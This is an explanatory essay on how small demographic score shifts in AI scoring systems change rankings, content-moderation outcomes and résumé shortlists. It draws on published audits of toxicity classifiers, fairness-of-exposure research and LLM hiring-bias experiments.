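In most real rankings, the competing scores are closer together than in random pairs, but not equal. For example, a job site that first filters out unqualified applicants has a narrower spread of scores left to rank. If the filter reduces σ from 0.30 to 0.03, an applicant favored by a shift of 0.03 ranks higher in 76% of random pairs instead of 52.8%. The σ in the formula must therefore be calculated from only the items being ranked.

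A shift can go in almost the same direction every time and still barely change a ranking. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) found this using masculine and feminine versions of invented freelancer profiles in five languages. Eleven search models ranked each version against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions. The researchers measured the direction of the shift with a variant of the rank-biserial correlation that compares the two versions of each profile and leaves out ties. On English profiles, where the versions differ by a few pronouns, the correlation was at least 0.98 in absolute value for three models, two of which favoured the masculine version and one the feminine. Yet the average profile moved less than half a place, and the top ten stayed the same.

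In French, the gender of a profile also affects job titles and adjectives, so the two versions differ in many more words. One model, E5 (base), moved French profiles by 525 places on average, nearly always in favour of the masculine version. Most of those moves happened far below the part of the list a recruiter would read, but when at least one twin reached the top ten, both did so in only 20% of cases. Another model, Arctic Embed (m), moved French profiles by 162 places on average with a correlation of −0.03, so neither version had a consistent advantage.

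### When a reordered rubric changes the winner

The top-ranked item can change even when the items stay the same. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six freely downloadable language models grade answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric, a list that describes what each grade means. The models graded each answer ten times with the descriptions in the usual order, from 1 to 5, and ten times with varied orders that put every grade in every position equally often. Among prompts with four competing answers, the answer with the highest average grade differed between the two conditions on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and the data set.

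This is not a demographic effect, since no name or group word changed and the models used the same rubrics for all four answers. If the change in order had raised every grade equally, the ranking would have stayed the same, so the winners changed because the answers' grades shifted by different amounts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest overall preference for any position in the rubric, picked a different winner on 21% to 38% of prompts.

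Ties probably account for part of the result. With the usual order, the models gave nearly the same whole-number grade each time, so several of the four answers must often have shared the top grade. Averaging over different orders gives finer scores that can separate tied answers. Either way, a word swap test on a ranking needs the same check against trivial edits as a test on single answers.

### Who is in the top k?

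A recruiter who invites the ten highest-scoring applicants is making a top-k selection, with k equal to ten. The tenth applicant's score acts as a cut-off, and a smaller k makes it stricter. Unlike selection with a fixed cut-off, top-k selection has a fixed number of places, so one group can gain a place only if the other loses one.

The table assumes a pool of 10,000 equally good items, half from each group, whose scores follow a bell curve. The impact ratio is the disfavoured group's selection rate divided by the favoured group's.

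| Items selected (k) | Favoured share, δ/σ = 0.1 | Impact ratio | Favoured share, δ/σ = 0.3 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52% | 0.92 | 56% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0.84 | 63% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.77 | 69% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 58% | 0.71 | 73% | 0.36 |

As k falls, the favoured group takes a larger share of the selection but gains fewer places. With a standardised shift of 0.1, it gains about 100 places when k is 5,000, 44 when k is 1,000 and less than one when k is 10.

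The effect of a small shift on the top of a ranking depends on how the highest scores are distributed. Suppose 1,000 items have scores that run evenly from 0 to 1, and a word lowers the scores of half of them by 0.03. The top 15 then all come from the other half, the favoured group, because about 15 of its 500 items score above 0.97 and no lowered item can. The favoured group also leads by about 15 places in larger selections, but that lead is a smaller share of the places. It has about 58 of the top 100 and 258 of the top 500. But if the share of items above a score halves with every 0.1 increase in the score, a shift of 0.03 gives the favoured group about 55% of the places, however few items are selected.

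Human selectors face a similar problem. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a committee that chooses finalists to interview while unconscious bias skews its estimates of one group's potential.

### The job-seeker example

Counting places treats a fall from 1st to 31st like a fall from 500th to 530th, although far fewer people look at the 500th item. Exposure takes this into account. A common formula for the exposure at position j is:

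exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The first six positions get exposure weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. An item loses 80% of its exposure if it falls from 1st to 31st, but less than 1% if it falls from 500th to 530th.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses this formula in an example that later work on fair rankings often builds on. A website ranks six applicants for a software engineering job. Three men have scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means 77% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all three men above all three women, although the groups' averages differ by only 0.03.

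The women's mean exposure is 0.39 and the men's is 0.71, so the women get 45% less exposure, not 30% less as Singh and Joachims report. The 30% figure may come from the shares of total exposure, which are 64.5% for the men and 35.5% for the women. Those shares differ by about 29 percentage points, and the women's share is 29% below an equal split. Singh and Joachims later calculate that the men get 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance, which also implies that the women get about 45% less exposure.

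They treat the 0.03 in their example as a real difference in relevance, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it could come from 3% of employers being biased. Suppose instead that it is entirely a score shift. The women are then as relevant as the men, with true scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the system subtracts 0.03 from each woman's score. The next table shows how shifts of other sizes would affect the same six people.

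| Shift against the women | Order (M = man, W = woman) | Men's mean exposure | Women's mean exposure | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three ties, broken at random | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0% |
| 0.005 | M W M W M W | 0.63 | 0.47 | 25% |
| 0.015 | M M W M W W | 0.69 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 0.03 | M M M W W W | 0.71 | 0.39 | 45% |
| 0.30 | M M M W W W | 0.71 | 0.39 | 45% |

Even the smallest shift causes more than half of the women's final shortfall in exposure, because it breaks all three ties in the men's favour. Once the shift exceeds 0.02, every woman in this list ranks below every man, so a larger shift cannot reduce the women's exposure any further.

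If the scores are further apart, the same shift may not change the ranking. For example, if the men score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 and the women score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, taking 0.03 off the women's scores leaves them at 0.77, 0.57 and 0.37, and the order stays the same. The women have 25% less exposure than the men because of their original scores, and the shift doesn't change that gap.

The size of the loss also depends on how quickly attention falls from one position to the next. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which a reader continues from each item to the next with a fixed probability. In the original example, the women get 49% less exposure than the men if that probability is 80%, and 88% less if it is 50%. A website would have to measure how far its own visitors read to quantify the harm.

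### Should exposure follow rank or merit?

In the traditional view, the job-seeker ranking is correct. Under the Probability Ranking Principle, the best list for the searcher puts the items most likely to be relevant first, regardless of how this divides exposure among them. An employer who reads only the first few profiles is slightly more likely to find a suitable applicant if the three men come first.

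Singh and Joachims object that a tiny lead in relevance should not bring so much more exposure, and that ranking systems have responsibilities to the people they rank as well as to searchers. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) proposes that the attention each person receives should be proportional to their relevance. A single list can hardly achieve this because, as *What's in a Query* (2025) points out, attention usually falls down the list at a very different rate from relevance. Biega and her co-authors therefore add up attention over many rankings, in which people with similar scores can take turns at the top.

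Diaz and colleagues defend another principle, that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure and more relevant items should still come first. Under this principle, the male job seekers' extra exposure is unfair if 0.80 and 0.77 count as the same level of relevance, and entirely allowed if they don't.

These views lead to very different allocations. With the original scores, the women's mean exposure is 55% of the men's if exposure follows rank, 96% if it is proportional to average relevance (0.76 against 0.79), and 100% if both groups must get the same average. If the 0.03 gap is a score shift rather than a real difference in relevance, proportional exposure therefore reduces the women's loss from 45% to about 4%.

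When scores are close, giving men and women equal exposure barely lowers the quality of a ranking. Singh and Joachims calculate a drop from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%, on a standard measure. But if the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would put a poor match in roughly every second place. This is a serious objection to equal exposure as a general rule, but a weaker one to evening out exposure where scores are close, which is also where small shifts do most of their harm.

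A weakness of proportional exposure is that it takes the scores at face value. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) argues that researchers developed relevance scores to put useful results first and have not shown that the scores measure what a person deserves. If a system underestimates one group's relevance, it will also give that group too little exposure. The scores must also be comparable between people, and relevance scores estimated from clicks may not be, because clicks come mostly from items that already rank near the top.

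"Proportional" also has no clear meaning on many scales. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, someone who scores 0.4 does not deserve twice as much attention as someone who scores 0.2, and adding 1 to every score would change the allocation without changing anyone's rank. When an operator suspects that a ranking is biased but cannot correct it, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless of score. This removes the effect of the shift, but also the effect of any real difference in relevance.

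Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) lists both proportional exposure and parity between groups among the principles in current use. According to *Beyond Exposure* (2026), proportional exposure is the most common standard, but exposure is only a stand-in for what people earn from being seen. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which covers matching services, adds that meeting a fair exposure target does not necessarily keep users active.

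*Equity vs. Equality* (2026) distinguishes exposure-based fairness from rules that set a minimum share of the top positions for each group. The difference matters when only the top positions bring any benefit. If an employer interviews the first three job seekers in the original example, all three interviews go to men, even though the women have 35.5% of the exposure.

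## What do the shifts do in content moderation?

Some websites show a comment's toxicity score to a human moderator, who makes the decision. Others let the software handle the clear cases and send only comments near the cut-off to a person. A small blog may delete every comment above the cut-off. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes these arrangements and lists milder penalties, such as a warning label, an age barrier or exclusion from recommendations. Developers of language models also use toxicity scores to remove documents from training text.

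The density rule applies most directly to automatic deletion, because the score alone decides the outcome. Human review corrects upward shifts better than downward ones. Suppose a site leaves up comments that score below 0.40, deletes those that score 0.80 or more, and sends the rest to a moderator. A word that adds 0.03 moves some harmless comments from just below 0.40 into the queue, where a careful moderator will approve them after a delay. A word that subtracts 0.03 moves some abusive comments from just above 0.40 out of the queue, and no moderator sees them unless a reader complains. The upward shift also moves some comments from just below 0.80 out of the queue, and the site deletes them without review. Moderators may also trust the score too much (automation bias), and then review corrects fewer errors.

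A site that reduces a comment's visibility in proportion to its score has no cut-off, so every comment containing the demographic word loses a little of its audience. If the site instead sorts comments by score, the loss depends on the gaps between neighbouring scores.

An upward shift harms speakers. The people who write about a group are often its members, describing their own lives or answering abuse, and wrongful removals can lead them to censor themselves or leave. When scores shift downward, more abuse stays up, which harms its targets. If "gay" raises every score, for example, the site deletes more harmless comments about gay people but also catches more of the abuse against them.

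People disagree about where the balance should lie. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. LGBTQ+ people are among those who lose most from wrongful flags, but with other factors held equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others.

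### Why identity words raise toxicity scores

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, reported that an early toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) summarises the explanation that identity words appeared much more often in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, so the model learned to treat the words as signs of toxicity.

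This effect can be strong. If a word is five times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, then, taken alone, it multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by five, which raises a 10% chance to 36%. That estimate is wrong for the man who is describing himself, though it may be sound for the training comments as a whole.

Dixon and colleagues added harmless comments containing identity words to the training data until those words were no longer so concentrated in harmful comments. Borkan and colleagues (2019) then introduced measures of bias for real comments. According to its *Research* page, Jigsaw also ran a public competition to reduce this bias, using about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform.

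Training on the competition data only partly helped. Venkit and colleagues compared the original toxic-bert with a version trained on that data by inserting everyday disability terms, such as "deaf" and "mentally handicapped", into real sentences from Reddit and Twitter. The average toxicity score was 0.48 with the original model and 0.25 with the newer one, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 for terms for people without disabilities. In ten invented templates, however, the newer model had the larger shift, 0.10 against 0.06. A model's average on one set of sentences therefore appears to be a poor guide to how it will score another.

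Zhao and colleagues point out that training a model to ignore identity words altogether can make it miss hate speech, because those words can be essential for recognising it. For example, "They should all be deported" is hard to judge without knowing who "they" are.

### Filtering of training data

The effect of filtering training data by toxicity score is harder to see than a deleted comment, because nobody is told when a document is removed. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained more models on C4 after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

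Many documents score close to such low cut-offs. About 35% scored between 0.05 and 0.10, an average density of 7. If scores were spread evenly over that range, a word that added 0.01 to every score would raise the share of documents removed at a cut-off of 0.10 by seven percentage points. Only 0.6% of documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter mostly removed text that Perspective rated unlikely to be toxic.

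Welbl and colleagues had the models continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs from the unfiltered model and in 4.1% of those flagged for scoring above 0.5. An output containing the word was therefore about six times as likely to be flagged as the average output. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of flagged outputs contained "gay". The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

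The strictest filter made flagged outputs much rarer. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 17%. As genuine abuse becomes rarer, false positives make up more of the outputs that are still flagged, so the jump to 30.2% does not mean that filtering made the model write more abuse about gay people. The number of harmless mentions is uncertain. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

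Ratings by several people gave stronger evidence of false positives in general. After the strongest measures against toxicity, raters judged most outputs that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a description of a beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text about some groups, as measured by loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for the female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. This harms people who later use the model, and they have no removed post that a moderator could restore.

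In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If researchers use the same scorer for both, a model can score well by avoiding harmless text that the scorer rates as toxic, and the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* audits services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and also Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. In one test, they swapped 34 pairs of terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian", in both invented sentences and real posts.

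Most minority terms raised the scores, but by very different amounts. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, about eight times the shift often reported for gender and race in sentiment systems, which is 3% of the scale. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Terms for women and Black people had fairly small effects, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest shifts overall.

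The shifts were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because hateful sentences already scored near the top of the scale. Where abuse already scores well above the cut-off, the extra points don't change the outcome, but they may push a harmless comment over the cut-off. This weakens the argument that a high score for "gay" protects gay people from abuse.

The audit also compared error rates on labelled test sets, in which each group has different sentences. One of these sets, ToxiGen, is mostly machine-written, and its hate is subtle rather than openly abusive. Google's service flagged 385 of its 400 sentences about Jewish people, but only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also had very high false positive rates for sentences about Muslims, yet in the word swap test, "Muslim" did not raise Google's scores by much.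 Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those sentences, such as "Islam", caused the false positives. A group's high false positive rate is therefore weak evidence about how its name affects scores.

Missed hate was an even larger problem in ToxiGen. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. It still scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower cut-off would have caught more of the hateful sentences. Moving the cut-off would have had more effect than any plausible correction for identity words.

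These figures describe the services in 2024. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped taking new usage requests for Perspective after February 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool before the service closes on 31 December. In 2021 Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*.

The replacements for Perspective also have problems. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the open-source tool Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free service without changing the service's name. Newer tools such as Llama Guard let each site write its own rules as instructions. A site that switches will face different shifts and a different density of scores, so it cannot rely on an old audit of Perspective.

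### The identity-controlled audit of 2026

The most careful recent test of identity words is the one by Wang and Song. Its 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, come from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detectors. The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, the two researchers calculated the excess miss rate:

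excess miss rate = group's miss rate − average miss rate of the other six groups

Every group appears in the same hateful templates, so a difference in wording cannot cause the excess. All four language models did well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful statements caught and the share of harmless ones passed.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess miss rate for women (points) | 95% interval |
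|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

The most accurate model had the second-largest gap, and the least accurate had the smallest. Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful statements about women, compared with 1–2% of the same statements about other groups. Its miss rate for statements about immigrants was 2.9 percentage points higher than for the rest. The 2021 paper that introduced HateCheck found a gap in the same direction for women in older classifiers.

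Each model also generated a short reason for its verdict. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the statement about women. These reasons may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but a human moderator would read them alongside it.

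Some of these misses are debatable. GLM missed "I really am just going to murder that woman", which a reader could take as a threat against one person rather than hatred of women. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A site with a separate rule against threats should still remove the comment. Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be defended in the same way because it is about women in general.

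Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a real improvement of several points. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations referred to this omission.

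Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not solve the problem either. The models' stated confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between groups. For MiniMax, 84% of errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so a queue for low-confidence verdicts would miss most of them.

### What happens to older claims of over-flagging

On the full test suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people used reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. HateCheck includes such statements only for some groups, so the raw rates compare different kinds of sentences. With the wording held fixed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, and most other apparent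 gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero.

This undermines claims that rest on raw false positive rates, for both language models and older systems, but not the older word swap tests, which also held the rest of the wording fixed. The 0.24 shift for "gay" in 2024 is still good evidence that the word itself raised scores in those services. It seems most likely that identity words did cause false positives in older classifiers, that raw comparisons often exaggerated the share they caused, and that some newer language models have largely stopped making this error but still miss hate against women.

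The evidence for that improvement is limited. With 96 harmless templates, one extra error changes a group's false positive rate by about a percentage point, so the test could easily miss a small gap. All four models come from Chinese companies, and all the statements are in English. Wang and Song analysed verdicts rather than toxicity scores. A word could raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.10 to 0.30 without changing the verdict, and a site with a stricter policy might still remove the sentence.

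MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted or referred to hate speech to challenge it. The error rate was about the same for all groups, but these errors are still harmful because the people who respond to abuse are often its targets.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Identity words affect the scores of comments about a group, whoever writes them. Dialect also affects the scores of comments that members of a group write on any subject. For example, a speaker of African-American English can get a higher toxicity score for a comment about football, and testing with a list of identity words will not detect this.

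Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to score tweets in African-American English and in what researchers call White-aligned English. The African-American English tweets averaged 0.36 and the White-aligned tweets 0.26, and the shares scoring above 0.5 were 27.9% and 15.4%. Ghimire found a similar gap with toxic-bert, 0.279 against 0.148, using tweets from the same corpus.

The two sets contain different tweets by different people, not the same tweets with words swapped, and software assigned the dialect labels. Some of the gap may come from swearing or from what the tweets were about. Ghimire also treated every tweet as harmless when calculating false positives, though some surely were not. A cleaner test would score the same message in both dialects, as in Ghimire's example pair, "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying".

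Human ratings suggest that at least part of the dialect gap comes from errors in the scores. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered language model continue tweets in each dialect, 25 times per tweet. By Perspective's scores, at least one continuation was toxic for 72% of the African-American English tweets and 59% of the other tweets. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters read only 100 samples per dialect, so there may still be a modest real difference.

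A reclaimed slur can be an insult from an outsider and a greeting between friends, so the text alone has no correct score. A word swap test helps little here because the slur has no neutral counterpart that serves the same purpose in the sentence. To judge such a comment, a moderator needs to know who wrote it and to whom, but the services in *Lost in Moderation* received only the text.

To see how much each of these causes contributes, Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and from HateXplain, a set of posts written by people. The table gives the share they attributed to each of six causes.

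| Apparent cause of the false positive | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity word in a neutral statement | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement about a group | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Slur, not reclaimed | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reply to hate speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
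| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Neutral and descriptive statements together account for 22% to 53% of the errors, far more than dialect or reclaimed slurs. That order could be different on a real site, because the shares depend on which sentences the test sets contain. A forum where many people write in African-American English, for example, would produce more errors from dialect. The readers also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful, contrary to the original labels.

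### Evidence on actual removals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test sentences or old posts that researchers scored themselves. Outside auditors can measure how a service scores a sentence, but they cannot see which cut-off a website uses, how many of its comments score near it, or what its moderators do next.

Some research is closer to real moderation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), who reported that both humans and machines silence people who share encounters with racism online. In interviews and surveys, disabled creators have also described wrongful removals and self-censorship, according to *Lost in Moderation*. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research by Zangl (2025) in which toxicity tools on civic platforms treated content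 about minority groups inconsistently. These findings make real harm likely but do not isolate the effect of a single word, since an account of racism differs from other posts in much more than its identity words.

Platforms hold the records that could answer the question, but the quality figures they publish help little. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, explains that platforms usually report precision, the share of enforcement decisions in a random sample that experts judge correct. Platforms produce this figure themselves, and outsiders rarely check it.

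Precision can differ widely between groups even when the overall figure is accurate. Suppose a site removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, so its precision is 95%. If 1,000 of the removed posts mention gay people and 300 of those removals are wrong, precision is 70% for these posts and about 98% for the rest. Precision also leaves out abuse that the site failed to remove, so it would not show a gap like the one for hateful statements about women.

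## What do the shifts do when applicants are scored and shortlisted?

In hiring, researchers can reproduce the whole path from a name to a decision by writing the résumés, having a language model score them and choosing the cut-off. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* with about 361,000 invented applicants for 20 kinds of entry-level job. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random, following the patterns in 25,000 real résumés, and added a name typical of a Black or white man or woman. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Because the groups' qualifications are the same on average, a difference in their average scores is a score shift caused by the names.

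Black men scored 0.303 points lower than comparable white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher, and Black women scored 0.379 points higher. All three shifts are under 0.4% of the scale.

An and colleagues then supposed that an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants. At that cut-off, Black men's chance of selection was 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's.

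The density rule connects the two results. On a bell curve, the top 35% starts 0.385 standard deviations above the mean, where the density is 0.370/σ. So:

0.303 × 0.370 / σ ≈ 0.014, which gives σ ≈ 8 points

The standardised shift is then about 0.04. If a spread of 8 points is roughly right, it should also predict the outcome for the women.

| Group | Score shift against white men | Predicted change in selection (points) | Measured change (points) | Approximate selection rate | Impact ratio |
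|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.8 | +1.7 | 36.3% | 1.00 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.0 | +1.4 | 36.0% | 0.99 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6% | 0.95 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 33.2% | 0.91 |

The prediction closely matches the result for Black women and is somewhat low for white women. The bell curve is only an approximation, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If scores differed only in steps of five points, an average loss of 0.303 points would mean that, on balance, about six in every hundred Black men dropped one step. Of those six, 1.4 dropped from 80 to 75. The others dropped elsewhere on the scale, where this employer has no cut-off but another might.

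Black men's selection rate is 0.96 times white men's and 0.91 times that of Black women, the most selected group. The US four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.80 as possible evidence of discrimination, and both ratios are well above that. If an employer accepted only the top 1%, the ratio of Black men's rate to white men's would fall to about 0.90, assuming the bell curve holds that far up the scale.

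Testing race without separating men from women would have hidden most of this. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.074 points below white applicants, which is not significant at the 5% level. Black women scored 0.156 points above white women, which offset about half of the gap between Black and white men.

The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 adds GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. According to the researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The summary reports the size of these differences only for GPT-3.5. It also estimates that such shifts could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 white women in the US labour force. That calculation applies one model's shift and one cut-off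 to the whole country, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of scale than as a prediction.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) that allows a rough comparison with human recruiters. Across more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men is of a similar size, although Black women gained from their names.

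### When only the highest score counts

With a cut-off of 80, a shift of 0.3 points does not change the outcome for most applicants. But it can change who is selected when a recruiter takes only the top scorer from a pool of very similar applicants.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested that case in Singapore. They generated one résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They left out names to see what remains after an employer removes them. Counting the originals, this produced 4,100 résumés, which 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored from 1 to 100.

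The main measure was the top-score rate, the share of jobs in which a group's résumé received the highest score for that job, with ties allowed. A model that ignored the added lines would give all 41 résumés the same score, so every group's rate would be 100%. The actual average was about 30%. Within each model, the highest and lowest groups' rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Across all models, Chinese men ranked highest and Malay women lowest.

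The rates are so low because the measure doesn't account for the size of a score difference. If 40 résumés score 85 and one scores 86, the 40 miss the top score just as they would if the other résumé had scored 99. Suppose a model gives every résumé 85, except that each has a 2% chance of getting 86. In 56% of jobs, at least one of the 41 résumés gets 86, and every résumé with 85 misses the top score.

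Now suppose that one group's five résumés each have a 4% chance of the extra point instead of 2%. The group's average score rises by 0.02 points, a fifteenth of the shift that An and colleagues measured for Black men. But its top-score rate rises to 58%, compared with 49% for each of the other groups. That gap is larger than the average gap in the Singapore study.

The low average rate therefore mostly shows that models react to irrelevant text at all, while the gap between groups shows whether the reaction favours anyone. Several models had small gaps and very low rates. Tan and colleagues infer from this that small score shifts can decide who reaches the shortlist. This holds when near-identical applicants compete for one place. Most real pools are more varied and most shortlists are longer, so a one-point shift would usually matter less than these rates suggest.

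Some of the added lines might also be relevant to the work. Belonging to a robotics club, for example, can indicate technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a further test on four models in which only the applicants' languages differed and the jobs did not ask for any. All four models chose the version with Mandarin most often. The difference between the most and least favoured languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini. Mandarin could still be useful in many Singapore workplaces that don't advertise for it, so this test does not entirely separate ethnicity from skill.

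Telling four of the smaller models that identical candidates should receive identical scores reduced the average gap in top-score rates only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

### Comparing applicants instead of scoring them

A language model can also choose between applicants without scoring them. Tan and colleagues had the same 18 models compare each marked résumé with the unmarked original. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 6.5 percentage points, almost the same as with scoring, so these results give no reason to think that comparison is more biased.

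*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, January 2026) had a contrasting result. The researchers, who work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, combined 10,800 invented profiles of software developers with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate each match from 0 to 10. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name raised the average rating by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name raised it by 0.001, but neither effect was statistically significant. Having too little experience lowered the rating by 2.25 points.

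When the model had to rank three profiles, names carried more weight relative to other features. This result is preliminary because it appears only in a chart of each feature's share of the total weight, and a name's share can grow simply because the weight on experience shrinks. Also, the ranking prompt printed in the paper is a copy of the scoring prompt, so the exact task is unclear.

There is still good reason to expect such an effect, because a ranking cannot leave two equal applicants tied, so even a tiny preference decides between them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined this with nine models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different demographic signals, such as a name or an award from an association for one group. The models could choose either applicant or neither.

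For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of these equal pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. For GPT-5, a name could therefore affect which candidate it chose in at most 2% of pairs. When the researchers removed the option to decline, so that the models had to choose a candidate from every pair, they generally selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

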